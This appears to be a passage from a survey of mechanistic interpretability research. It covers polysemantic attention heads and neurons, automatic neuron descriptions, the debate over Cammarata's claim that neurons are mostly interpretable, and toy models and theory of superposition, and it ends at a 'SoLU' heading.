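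Wang and colleagues knew that the induction heads passed a "positional signal" about the repeated name to other heads, but could not say what it was. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the signal encodes whether the name first came before or after the word "and". They replaced the relevant activations with activations from prompts that had other names and extra text, but the same order around "and". This preserved 93% of the gap between the two names' logits. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% was left. The mechanism therefore depends partly on the word "and", which many natural sentences about two people don't contain.

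### Heads with several jobs

An induction head or a name mover is convenient to study because it seems to have one job. To see how common such heads are, Kissane and colleagues trained a dictionary on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 small. They joined the outputs of the layer's twelve heads into one vector, before the output matrix, so each latent's direction $d_i$ consists of one slice per head. The relative length of a slice indicates how much head *k* contributes to latent *i*:

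$$a_{ik} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Kissane and colleagues then inspected the ten latents with the highest values for each of the model's 144 heads. Only 14 heads had ten closely related latents. They estimate that the other 90% of heads are polysemantic, meaning they perform at least two unrelated tasks. For example, head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) both repeats digits from earlier in the text and completes web addresses. To check this without the dictionary, they ablated each head in layer 10 in turn, and removing 10.2 did the most damage on both tasks.

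The estimate depends on human judgement and on the quality of the dictionaries, whose reconstructions recovered between 76 and 99% of the loss, depending on the layer. People could interpret about 80% of a small sample of latents. Some heads may also have a single job too abstract to recognise from ten latents, and a head with two jobs can still be understandable. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) cites an earlier post by the same group as showing that attempts to interpret more than 90% of GPT-2's heads failed. This is more pessimistic than the published estimate, which is only that most heads do more than one thing.

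The dictionaries also distinguished heads that had looked redundant. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small are both induction heads, but 5.1 mostly acts only when at least two tokens match. When Kissane and colleagues broke the longer match by changing one token, head 5.1's average attention to the predicted position fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

Sharkey and colleagues conclude that single attention heads are no better as units of interpretation than single neurons.

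### Jobs spread over several heads

Heads can also share a task. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with superposition in neurons, where a model represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In 2024 the evidence from real models was still limited. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) began as a search for real examples. It notes that many heads seem to do the same thing on some kinds of text, but leaves clear examples of superposition to future work.

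The following year, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more direct test in *Progress on Attention*, which they asked readers to treat as preliminary. They trained dictionaries with 100,000 latents to predict the output of a layer in an 18-layer model. Each latent could move information with any mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each latent to one head, the dictionaries needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error, and the latents were harder to interpret. They also found sharing across layers, since one dictionary for the heads of two layers needed about half as many active latents as two separate dictionaries did.

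He and colleagues went further and replaced the attention layers. They trained about 6,000 small heads to replace the 12 in each layer of Pythia-160M. On any token, 64 of the small heads are active, and each writes in a single direction. About a quarter of the small heads do work that is spread over several of the original heads. One of them predicts "you" by induction, which two original heads share almost equally. In Llama-3.1-8B, the team found small heads for arithmetic. On "36+62=", three of them respond to the first number. One responds if the number is between 27 and 43, one if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and one if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

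The replacement layers have eight times as many parameters as the originals, and most of the small heads are inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that attention layers' outputs occupy relatively few dimensions and presents this as a difficulty for dictionaries in general. Still, both experiments indicate that the architecture's heads often don't match the units in which the model works. The simpler pieces into which Braun and colleagues decompose a model's weights can also span several heads.

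### Why a head attends where it does

Most of these results concern what information heads move. Kissane and colleagues leave the QK circuits unexplained, and Jermyn and colleagues call the formation of attention patterns the core remaining problem. For example, when a model answers a multiple-choice question, some head has to attend to one of the options, and the interesting part of the computation is how the model picks that option. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also points out that an attention pattern shows where a head attends but not why.

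Attention scores are hard to interpret because each one is a product. If 20 features are active at each of two positions, the score between them is a sum of up to 400 interactions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tries to turn such interactions into readable rules for GPT-2 small, but has no good description yet for cases where many positive and negative terms balance. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from simple pairs of query and key features. They found that roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction and that adding others hardly helped, and they suspected that simple pairs might not be enough. Replacement heads that got much worse with smaller QK circuits led He and colleagues to a similar suspicion, and in the end they let groups of heads share a QK circuit.

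Some scores are simpler. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits each query and key into its average and the part specific to the token:

$$(\bar{q} + q')\cdot(\bar{k} + k') = \bar{q}\cdot\bar{k} + \bar{q}\cdot k' + q'\cdot\bar{k} + q'\cdot k'$$

The first term shows whether the head favours nearby positions, and the second shows which tokens attract attention regardless of the current token. The last covers particular pairs of tokens, and in the paper's example a single pair of features dominates it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also traces one attention link to a few features, related to "large" and "opposite", but it does so in a model given extra training to make its attention sparse, so the explanation may not hold for the original model. Both examples are encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that they are typical.

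### How much of the attention layers people can read

Attention heads hold about a third of GPT-2 small's weights outside the embeddings, but researchers understand much less than that third. Each head has 196,608 weights. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit hold 6% of the weights outside the embeddings, and their roles are known only for one type of sentence. The 14 heads that seemed to have a single job hold 3.2%, and the inspection covered their outputs, not why they attend where they do. Half of each head's weights belong to the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, so even a complete account of what all 144 heads copy would cover only one sixth of the weights outside the embeddings.

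Attention's advantage is that researchers have found a few attention circuits they can describe exactly and test by intervention. The induction head is the best example because its weights, its behaviour on random text and the ablations all support the same explanation, at least in small models without MLPs.

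## Polysemantic neurons: what single MLP neurons respond to

Many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes it hard to explain an MLP layer one neuron at a time. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and neurons that respond to only one kind of input monosemantic. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for features in language models with sparse probes, simple classifiers that can use only a few neurons to detect a feature. They found clear examples of monosemantic neurons, but also features spread over polysemantic ones. They argue that polysemantic neurons stop researchers from splitting a network into parts that make sense separately.

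One neuron in a small language model that Anthropic researchers examined in 2023 responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### Mixed responses and their possible causes

Polysemanticity is an observation about when a neuron is active. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, is one explanation for it, and people often use the two words interchangeably. But a neuron can look polysemantic in a network that has neurons to spare. Suppose an MLP has to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*. It can use the identity

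$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

and approximate each square with a few neurons. A neuron that contributes to the first square may be active when *x* is large and also when *y* is large. A researcher who varies one number at a time will find two separate triggers, although the neuron simply tracks the sum.

People can also mistake one broad concept for several narrow ones. A neuron for legal language would respond to contracts, court judgments and statutes, which look different. A concept that has no name is harder to recognise. For example, a neuron might respond to tax notices, exam registrations and parking fines because they all tell the reader to act before a deadline. Someone who looked only at the topics would call it polysemantic.

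To exclude these cases, researchers have to propose a rule and check whether it predicts the neuron's response to new text. Such a rule is hard to find for the neuron in Anthropic's model. "Text with unusual punctuation" covers citations, HTTP requests and dialogue, but it misses ordinary Korean sentences and wrongly includes most source code. "Formulaic text" fits the citations and requests but not the dialogue. Unless someone finds a rule that passes the test, it is reasonable to call the neuron polysemantic. The four triggers also don't establish superposition, because they don't show how many features the whole model represents.

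### How people read a neuron

Researchers usually label a neuron by running the model on a large amount of text, recording the neuron's activation at every token and listing the passages with the highest values. These passages may be a small and unrepresentative part of what activates the neuron, so "Korean text" may be an incomplete label even if the top twenty passages are all Korean.

Suppose that, in a sample of a million tokens, a neuron has an activation of 10 on each of the 50 Korean tokens and an activation of 2 on 950 other tokens, which come from citations, dialogue and web requests. It is inactive everywhere else. The top twenty passages all fit the label "Korean", yet Korean makes up only 5% of the tokens on which the neuron is active. Even when tokens are weighted by activation, 79% of the total falls on text that isn't Korean.

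Sampling passages from the full range of activations gives a fairer picture of what a neuron responds to. In a gated MLP, that range includes negative values, because the activation is the product of two values computed from the residual stream. A strongly negative activation makes the neuron write to the stream in the opposite direction, so passages at the negative end may have little in common with those at the positive end.

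Weak activations are harder to interpret. They may be part of the neuron's function, or they may be noise that doesn't affect later layers. Listing more passages can't distinguish the two, but researchers can set just the weak activations to zero and see whether the model's predictions get worse.

The neuron's output weights give a second kind of evidence. In vocabulary projection, researchers multiply these weights by the unembedding matrix to score how strongly the neuron promotes each token. Geva and colleagues showed in 2022 that a neuron's output weights can promote a small set of tokens with related meanings. The technique requires no text, so it avoids the bias of a particular sample, but it shows what the neuron promotes rather than what activates it. It also works poorly for some neurons, such as those that regulate the model's confidence, because they don't need to favour any particular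 set of words. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) lists these confidence-regulating neurons among earlier discoveries.

### Automatic descriptions

In 2023 OpenAI automated the reading of activations for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 first read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. In a second step the language model saw only the description and some text, and it guessed the activation at each token. The score was, in essence, the correlation between the guesses $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

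$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \; \sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

When rescaled for the best fit, the guesses explain a share $\rho^2$ of the variance. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the correlation was at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 neurons, but that the descriptions did not capture the behaviour of the vast majority. At a lower threshold of about 0.7, where the guesses explain about half of the variance, the count was 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total.

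That figure does not mean that 98.3% of the neurons were polysemantic, because a neuron can also score low if GPT-4 overlooked a simple pattern, or described the pattern well but then guessed the activations badly.

A high score doesn't show that a neuron has only one meaning, either. In the invented example, a description that predicts activity only on Korean tokens has a correlation of 0.75 over the million tokens. The neuron would therefore pass the lower bar, even though the description misses 95% of the tokens that activate it.

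*DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, gives examples from a small Gemma model. One neuron responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, and its automatic interpretability score is 0.93. Another responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software and scores 0.79. A third responds to web styling and conversational prose and scores 0.64. *DUNE* judges all three difficult to capture in one description. So even with a newer pipeline, a neuron can score well and still respond to a mix of text types.

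Later pipelines tried to improve the descriptions. One optimises descriptions of the text that activates a neuron most, and another also gives the language model the neuron's vocabulary projection. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced a different kind of check, which generates new text to match the description. If the description is right, that text should activate the neuron.

### Splitting a neuron's weights

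Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to find a neuron's separate meanings in its weights. They start from the observation that neurons with one clear concept tend to affect a few tokens strongly and most tokens hardly at all. Kurtosis measures this. If $z_j$ is the score of token *j* in the projection of a weight vector, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over a vocabulary of *n* tokens, then

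$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( \frac{z_j - \mu}{\sigma} \right)^4$$

Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron instead raises the scores of one in every thousand tokens by an equal amount and doesn't change the rest, the kurtosis is about 1,000.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested this idea by comparing neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% of those in OLMo-7B. However, high kurtosis doesn't prove that a neuron has only one meaning.

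Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to a neuron's weight vector *w* that have a higher kurtosis than *w* itself. It does so by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\lambda \log\bigl(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(W_U v)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where *v* is a rotated copy of *w* and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The first term rewards directions that affect few tokens, and the second keeps *v* close to the neuron. The constant λ sets the balance between them. After finding one direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, the method masks the tokens that contributed most to its kurtosis and starts again. This forces the next channel to involve different words.

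The test used 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 channels extracted for each weight vector. The layers were chosen because their residual stream lines up well with the vocabulary. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 passages that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching passages activated the neuron significantly more on average than the others did.

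| Layer | Channels that passed | Best dictionary comparison | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

The dictionary comparison uses latents that point in nearly the same direction as the neuron's weights. This is an improvised baseline, because the dictionaries learned these latents from the residual stream rather than from individual neurons. ROTATE outperformed it in every layer, but more than half of the Gemma channels failed a fairly lenient test that requires only a difference between averages.

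Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channel descriptions into one account of each neuron. In direct comparisons, these accounts won two to three times as often as those from the two earlier pipelines, which supports the view that a single short label leaves out much of what a neuron does. But this result doesn't establish how many meanings a neuron has, because the method extracts 50 channels from any weight vector, even one with a single clear meaning, and nothing in the objective makes the channels unrelated to each other.

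### Cammarata's proposal

Whether a neuron's meanings are related became the main question in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped establish the standard view. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he co-authored influential research on vision neurons in 2020 and later launched OpenAI's work on automatic descriptions. He now thinks that he and others misread the evidence, and that most apparently arbitrary mixtures of meanings have an understandable origin.

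Cammarata's best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He reinterprets it as a detector of the V shape they share. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, but according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases make his proposal convincing, because the rule separates one dog-like face from another and extends to objects that seem unrelated to cats. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a later revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

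Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models develop through a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and acquires related ones. In extracts from his essay reprinted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the first and last patterns seem unrelated without the middle one. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and some strings in Base64, an encoding that turns data into apparently random characters. When Cammarata translated the Bengali and decoded the strings, he found "pr" there too.

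The "pr" neuron does seem to respond to a single trigger that appears in several forms. The "diy" neuron is harder to classify. Each of its patterns is related to the next, but predicting its activity still requires knowing all of them. A long enough chain of associations can also connect almost any two topics. Whether a neuron is polysemantic under a strict definition therefore depends on how close a relation must be for two inputs to count as related.

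Cammarata lists five possible reasons why a neuron may lack a good explanation: poor tools, poor explanations made with those tools, poor learning by the network, recursive generalization, and superposition. Poor learning includes the effects of architecture. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes an activation function called SoLU, which makes neurons in a layer compete and so encourages each to respond to one concept.

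### The 90% figure

In the essay's main result, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would, because a neuron with a clear job at each pole counts as two successes even if the jobs are unrelated. And if 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole.

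The figure is also not comparable with OpenAI's 1.7%, as thezvi warns, because the two numbers come from different models and use different standards. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the same model as in 2023, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70%, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. But the standards still differ. In 2023, a description had to predict half of the variance in a neuron's activations, while now someone has to judge that the neuron has a main meaning. The increase from 1.7% to 70% could come from better tools, a more lenient standard or both.

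Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too lenient. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he doesn't think the work significantly changes the overall picture. He also worries that explanations may be incomplete. In the example given in Hindustan Times, someone may correctly identify a neuron for pointed objects and still miss what it contributes when a neuron for socks is also active.

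The essay's causal demonstration doesn't fully resolve this worry. Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Cammarata removed 18 neurons associated with the film, the model answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers didn't change its answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) uses a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, to show that a comparison with random neurons can mislead. He selected 12 neurons that mattered when the model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

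When Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the gap barely changed, which suggests that the neurons did not carry information about the capitals. Their activations were nearly constant, typically differing by 0.12 from their average on the other questions, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even when the answer options changed places. Removing a neuron can therefore damage an answer without revealing what the neuron represents. Yavuz did not test Cammarata's 18 neurons and doesn't claim to refute his result.

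### What could displace the older account

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and his audit of language models preliminary. He would first need a definition of "related" that other people can apply without knowing which answer he expects before he could replace the view that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons. A good control would be to add the activations of two unrelated neurons and present the sum to the same judges as a real neuron. If they found one main function in most of these sums, the 90% figure would mean little.

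If recursive generalization is correct, the "diy" neuron should respond to "iy" earlier in training than to "do it yourself", and new responses should tend to be similar to earlier ones. Researchers can check this with copies of the model saved during training. If superposition is the main cause, the features that share a neuron should rarely occur together, but they need not be similar. Measuring both the similarity and the co-occurrence of features for many neurons would be more informative than collecting additional striking examples.

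*Neurons as an interpretable basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, is a partial quantitative test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer mixture-of-experts model. Shilov and colleagues describe the study as evidence that the model's neurons compute sparsely, with short descriptions that predict and simulate strong activations. Simulation is a better test than a plausible label, but a polysemantic neuron is most likely to seem to respond to only one thing when its activations are strong. The invented Korean neuron would also pass if the test ignored activations as low as 2.

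To displace the older account, descriptions like these would have to work for randomly chosen neurons across the full range of activations, both positive and negative. The loss would have to stay low when simulated activations replace the real ones, and groups of neurons would have to account for the model's predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B, Shilov and colleagues found small groups that explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts, against 3% for a random baseline. They note that their method may have missed other groups, so this result doesn't set an upper limit on what neurons can explain.

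## Superposition: more features than neurons

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Cammarata's proposal would partly replace this explanation of polysemanticity. Researchers had speculated about superposition for some years before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely.

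### The premises

The hypothesis first assumes that features are directions in the space of activations. If feature *i* has the value $x_i$ and the direction $W_i$, the activation vector is the sum

$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i$$

The features can be complicated functions of the text, but the activation vector has to be a linear function of their values. Elhage and colleagues consider this linear format natural for a neural network, because a neuron in the next layer can then pick out a feature with a single dot product.

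Each feature must also be rarely active. This is plausible for language, since most tokens have nothing to do with, say, Martin Luther King.

Next, there have to be more useful features than dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with *n*. One MLP layer in the four-layer model of Braun and colleagues has 3,072 neurons. If 100,000 features had random directions in that layer's space, the typical cosine between two of them would be 1/√3072, or about 0.018, which is close to the smallest average overlap possible. If 20 features were active with a value of 1, a dot product with the direction of an inactive feature would typically give about 0.08 instead of 0.

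This error is called interference. The last premise is that interference harms the network's performance less than leaving features out would. Rare features are seldom active together, so they seldom interfere with each other, and a nonlinear activation function can remove small amounts of interference.

The premises depend on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, but it lets them restate the hypothesis: a network with superposition is a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron.

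The hypothesis applies to both the residual stream and MLP neurons, but it is more surprising in the neurons. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is little reason to expect individual coordinates of the stream to mean anything. An MLP layer applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training. Elhage and colleagues propose that superposition works against this alignment.

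### The toy model

The toy model compresses a list of *n* feature values into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Column *i* of *W* is the direction of feature *i*, and *b* is a list of learned constants, the biases. In the synthetic data, each feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

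$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained the model to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

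The loss explains why the ReLU matters. For inputs with a single active feature of value 1, it is

$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 + b_i)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the model represents more features. The second sum is the loss from interference. If two directions have a negative dot product, the ReLU sets the interference to zero, so it adds no loss. A negative bias can do the same for small positive dot products, although it also shrinks the true values. A linear model can't remove interference this way, so any overlap adds to its loss.

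Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance and sparsity of an extra feature in very small models. Each model ignored the feature, stored it in superposition, or gave it its own dimension, and the transitions between these outcomes were sharp. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model with equally important features and distinguishes a partial phase, where the model stores more features than it has dimensions but leaves some out, from a full phase, where it represents them all.

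### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be constructed without training. Suppose a model has only one dimension in which to store two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. It can store them in opposite directions, *W* = [1, −1], with the biases set to zero. The stored number is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the model reconstructs the features as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*).

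| Active features | Probability | Probability if *p* = 0.05 | *h* | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − *p*)² | 0.9025 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.0475 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second only | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.0475 | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | *p*² | 0.0025 | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The code fails only when both features are active, so its expected squared error is 2*p*². The alternative is to store one feature exactly and always guess the average value, *p*, for the other. The expected error is then the variance of the missing feature, *p*(1 − *p*). Sharing is better when

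$$2p^2 < p(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If each feature is active 5% of the time, sharing produces a loss of 0.005 and omission produces a loss of 0.0475, which is 9.5 times as large. At 1%, the loss from omission is almost 50 times as large as the loss from sharing. At 50%, sharing produces twice the loss of omission.

The exact threshold depends on the alternatives allowed. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the same example but guess 0 for the missing feature. The error from omitting it is then *p*, so sharing is better whenever *p* is below 1/2. The threshold is also 1/2 if one guesses the average but tunes the weights and biases of the shared code, so that its output is a compromise between "neither" and "both" when *h* is 0. These changes hardly affect the result for rare features.

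Without the ReLU, sharing would not reduce the error. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, so its total error is *p*(1 − *p*), the same as from dropping one feature. This also matters for experiments on real models, because researchers often use linear probes to check whether a network represents something. At *p* = 0.05, a linear probe would explain 50% of a feature's variance, while the ReLU decoder would explain 95%.

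Even a nonlinear decoder can't recover every combination of features. Three features fit into a plane at angles of 120°, and the ReLU recovers any one of them perfectly when it is active alone. But if all three are active with the same value, their vectors add up to zero, just as when none is active.

### From the toy model to language models

The toy experiments show that training can produce superposition, but not that language models rely on it, because Elhage and colleagues built the sparsity and the surplus of features into the data. They wrote that it was "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks.

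Some indirect evidence for superposition comes from how loss depends on a model's width, *m*. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Liu and others, in which the loss of a toy model with strong superposition falls in proportion to 1/*m*. In open language models, the fitted exponent is 0.91, close to the predicted 1. The comparison treats every token in the vocabulary as a feature and inspects only the unembedding matrix, so it is evidence about how models represent 50,000 or more tokens in a few thousand dimensions, but not about their MLP neurons.

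### Computing with shared neurons

The toy model only stores features and reads them back. Its hidden dimensions have no activation function, so they resemble the residual stream more than an MLP layer. An MLP layer has to compute new features from existing ones, and doing this in superposition is harder than storing features.

In a small example from Elhage and colleagues, a network learned to compute the absolute values of its inputs. A separate circuit for each input would need two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. When the inputs were sparse, the network learned to share neurons between inputs instead. If a feature activated the wrong output, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

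*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the more general task of computing, for every pair of *m* on-or-off features, whether both are on. One neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU($x_1 + x_2 - 1$) is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features take 499,500 neurons.

An alternative construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it activates when at least two features in its subset are on. You can check whether two particular features are both on by averaging all the neurons connected to both.

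- If A and B are on and everything else is off, each of these neurons has an activation of 1, and so does the average.
- If A is on, B is off and some third feature C is on, only the neurons that also happen to be connected to C are active. These are a small fraction, so the average is close to 0.

Each neuron in this network contributes to many pairs, and none computes any particular pair by itself. If every feature has its own input coordinate, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of *m*. If the inputs are in superposition, the number grows roughly as the square root of *m*, according to the single-layer theorem (the paper's abstract gives a power of 2/3).

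These results concern very large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that the logarithmic factor in the first case is about 25 billion for a million features. The formula also divides by the square of the permitted error. With an error of 0.1 and all other constants ignored, it gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron per pair of features. The construction is therefore more useful as evidence that neurons can share such work in principle than as an estimate of how many neurons it would take.

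Hänni and colleagues also proved that anyone who knows the weights of a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights can read all these pairs out of it. A probe that reads "A and B" from a layer of neurons therefore doesn't show that the model learned to compute it, or that later layers use it.

### How many functions fit into a layer

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on this kind of sharing. The basic argument counts possibilities. Suppose one architecture has to be able to compute any ordered list of *M* different pairs, depending on how its weights are set. There are at least *M*! such lists, and each needs its own setting of the weights. A network with a constant number of layers of *n* neurons, and a constant number of bits per weight, has at most $2^{cn^2}$ settings for some constant *c*. So

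$$2^{cn^2} \ge M! \quad\Rightarrow\quad M \log M \lesssim c\,n^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\log n}\right)$$

Adler and Shavit extended the argument to networks that make some mistakes. They also built a network that comes close to the limit. It computes *M* pairs exactly with about √*M* · log *M* neurons when at most a fixed number of inputs are on. By contrast, the number of features that *n* neurons can store grows exponentially with *n*.

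With the constants set to 1 and logarithms in base 2, the limit for 3,072 neurons is about 800,000 functions, or 265 per neuron. This figure is only a rough guide, but the number of functions a layer can compute depends on its number of weights, which is far larger than its number of neurons. Even an accurate label for every neuron could therefore leave most of these functions undescribed.

The limit applies to architectures that can compute any list in the family. A network specialised for one fixed list may need fewer neurons. The construction of Hänni and colleagues, for instance, always computes all of the roughly *m*²/2 pairs, and does so with about √*m* neurons. This doesn't violate the limit, because the weights don't have to encode which pairs to compute.

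It is less clear whether ordinary training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features separately. In 2025, Braun and others found that this network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and they took this as a sign of computation in superposition. In 2026, Bhagat and others showed that the target output also contained a linear mixture of the features. When they removed the mixture, the network's advantage disappeared.

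Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the clean task. With squared error, it again handled half of the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, the network shared its neurons among features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Whether a network learns superposition on the same task can therefore depend on the loss. Language models use a different loss from both, so the experiment doesn't show what they learn.

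### Mixing by accident

Neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than lack of room, as in the earlier example of an MLP that multiplies two numbers. Rotation can also be a cause. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons, rotating both directions together by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions are still at right angles and don't interfere.

Training can also mix features by chance. Shi and colleagues summarise work by Lecomte and others (2024), which found that in small networks with at least as many neurons as features, the random initial weights can place several features closest to the same neuron. Regularisation that favours sparse activity, or noise during training, can then lock in that arrangement. As a rough illustration, if each of 100 features settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would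 have a one in a thousand chance of sharing a neuron. About five pairs would therefore share one, even though at least 900 neurons would be unused.

To establish superposition instead, researchers would need to recover more features than the layer has dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from having too few dimensions, from rotation or from chance. The distinction matters in practice because better initialisation or training might remove accidental mixing with little downside, whereas a model that loses superposition has to grow or give up features.

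### Features that are not single directions

Another objection is that some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues cite studies by Engels and others (2025) and Gurnee and others (2026) that found concepts spread over several dimensions and quantities that vary along curves. For example, if a model arranges the days of the week around a circle in a plane, it has one two-dimensional feature. A person who looks for separate directions might instead find seven overlapping features, one per day, and wrongly conclude that the model has squeezed seven features into two dimensions. The list of seven would also miss the order of the days.

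Such cases are compatible with superposition in general, which requires only that many features, not all, are directions. Features with several dimensions can also overlap. But such cases make counting directions an unreliable way to count features. Nobody yet knows how common such cases are in language models, so it is hard to say how much of the apparent crowding they explain.

### SoLU

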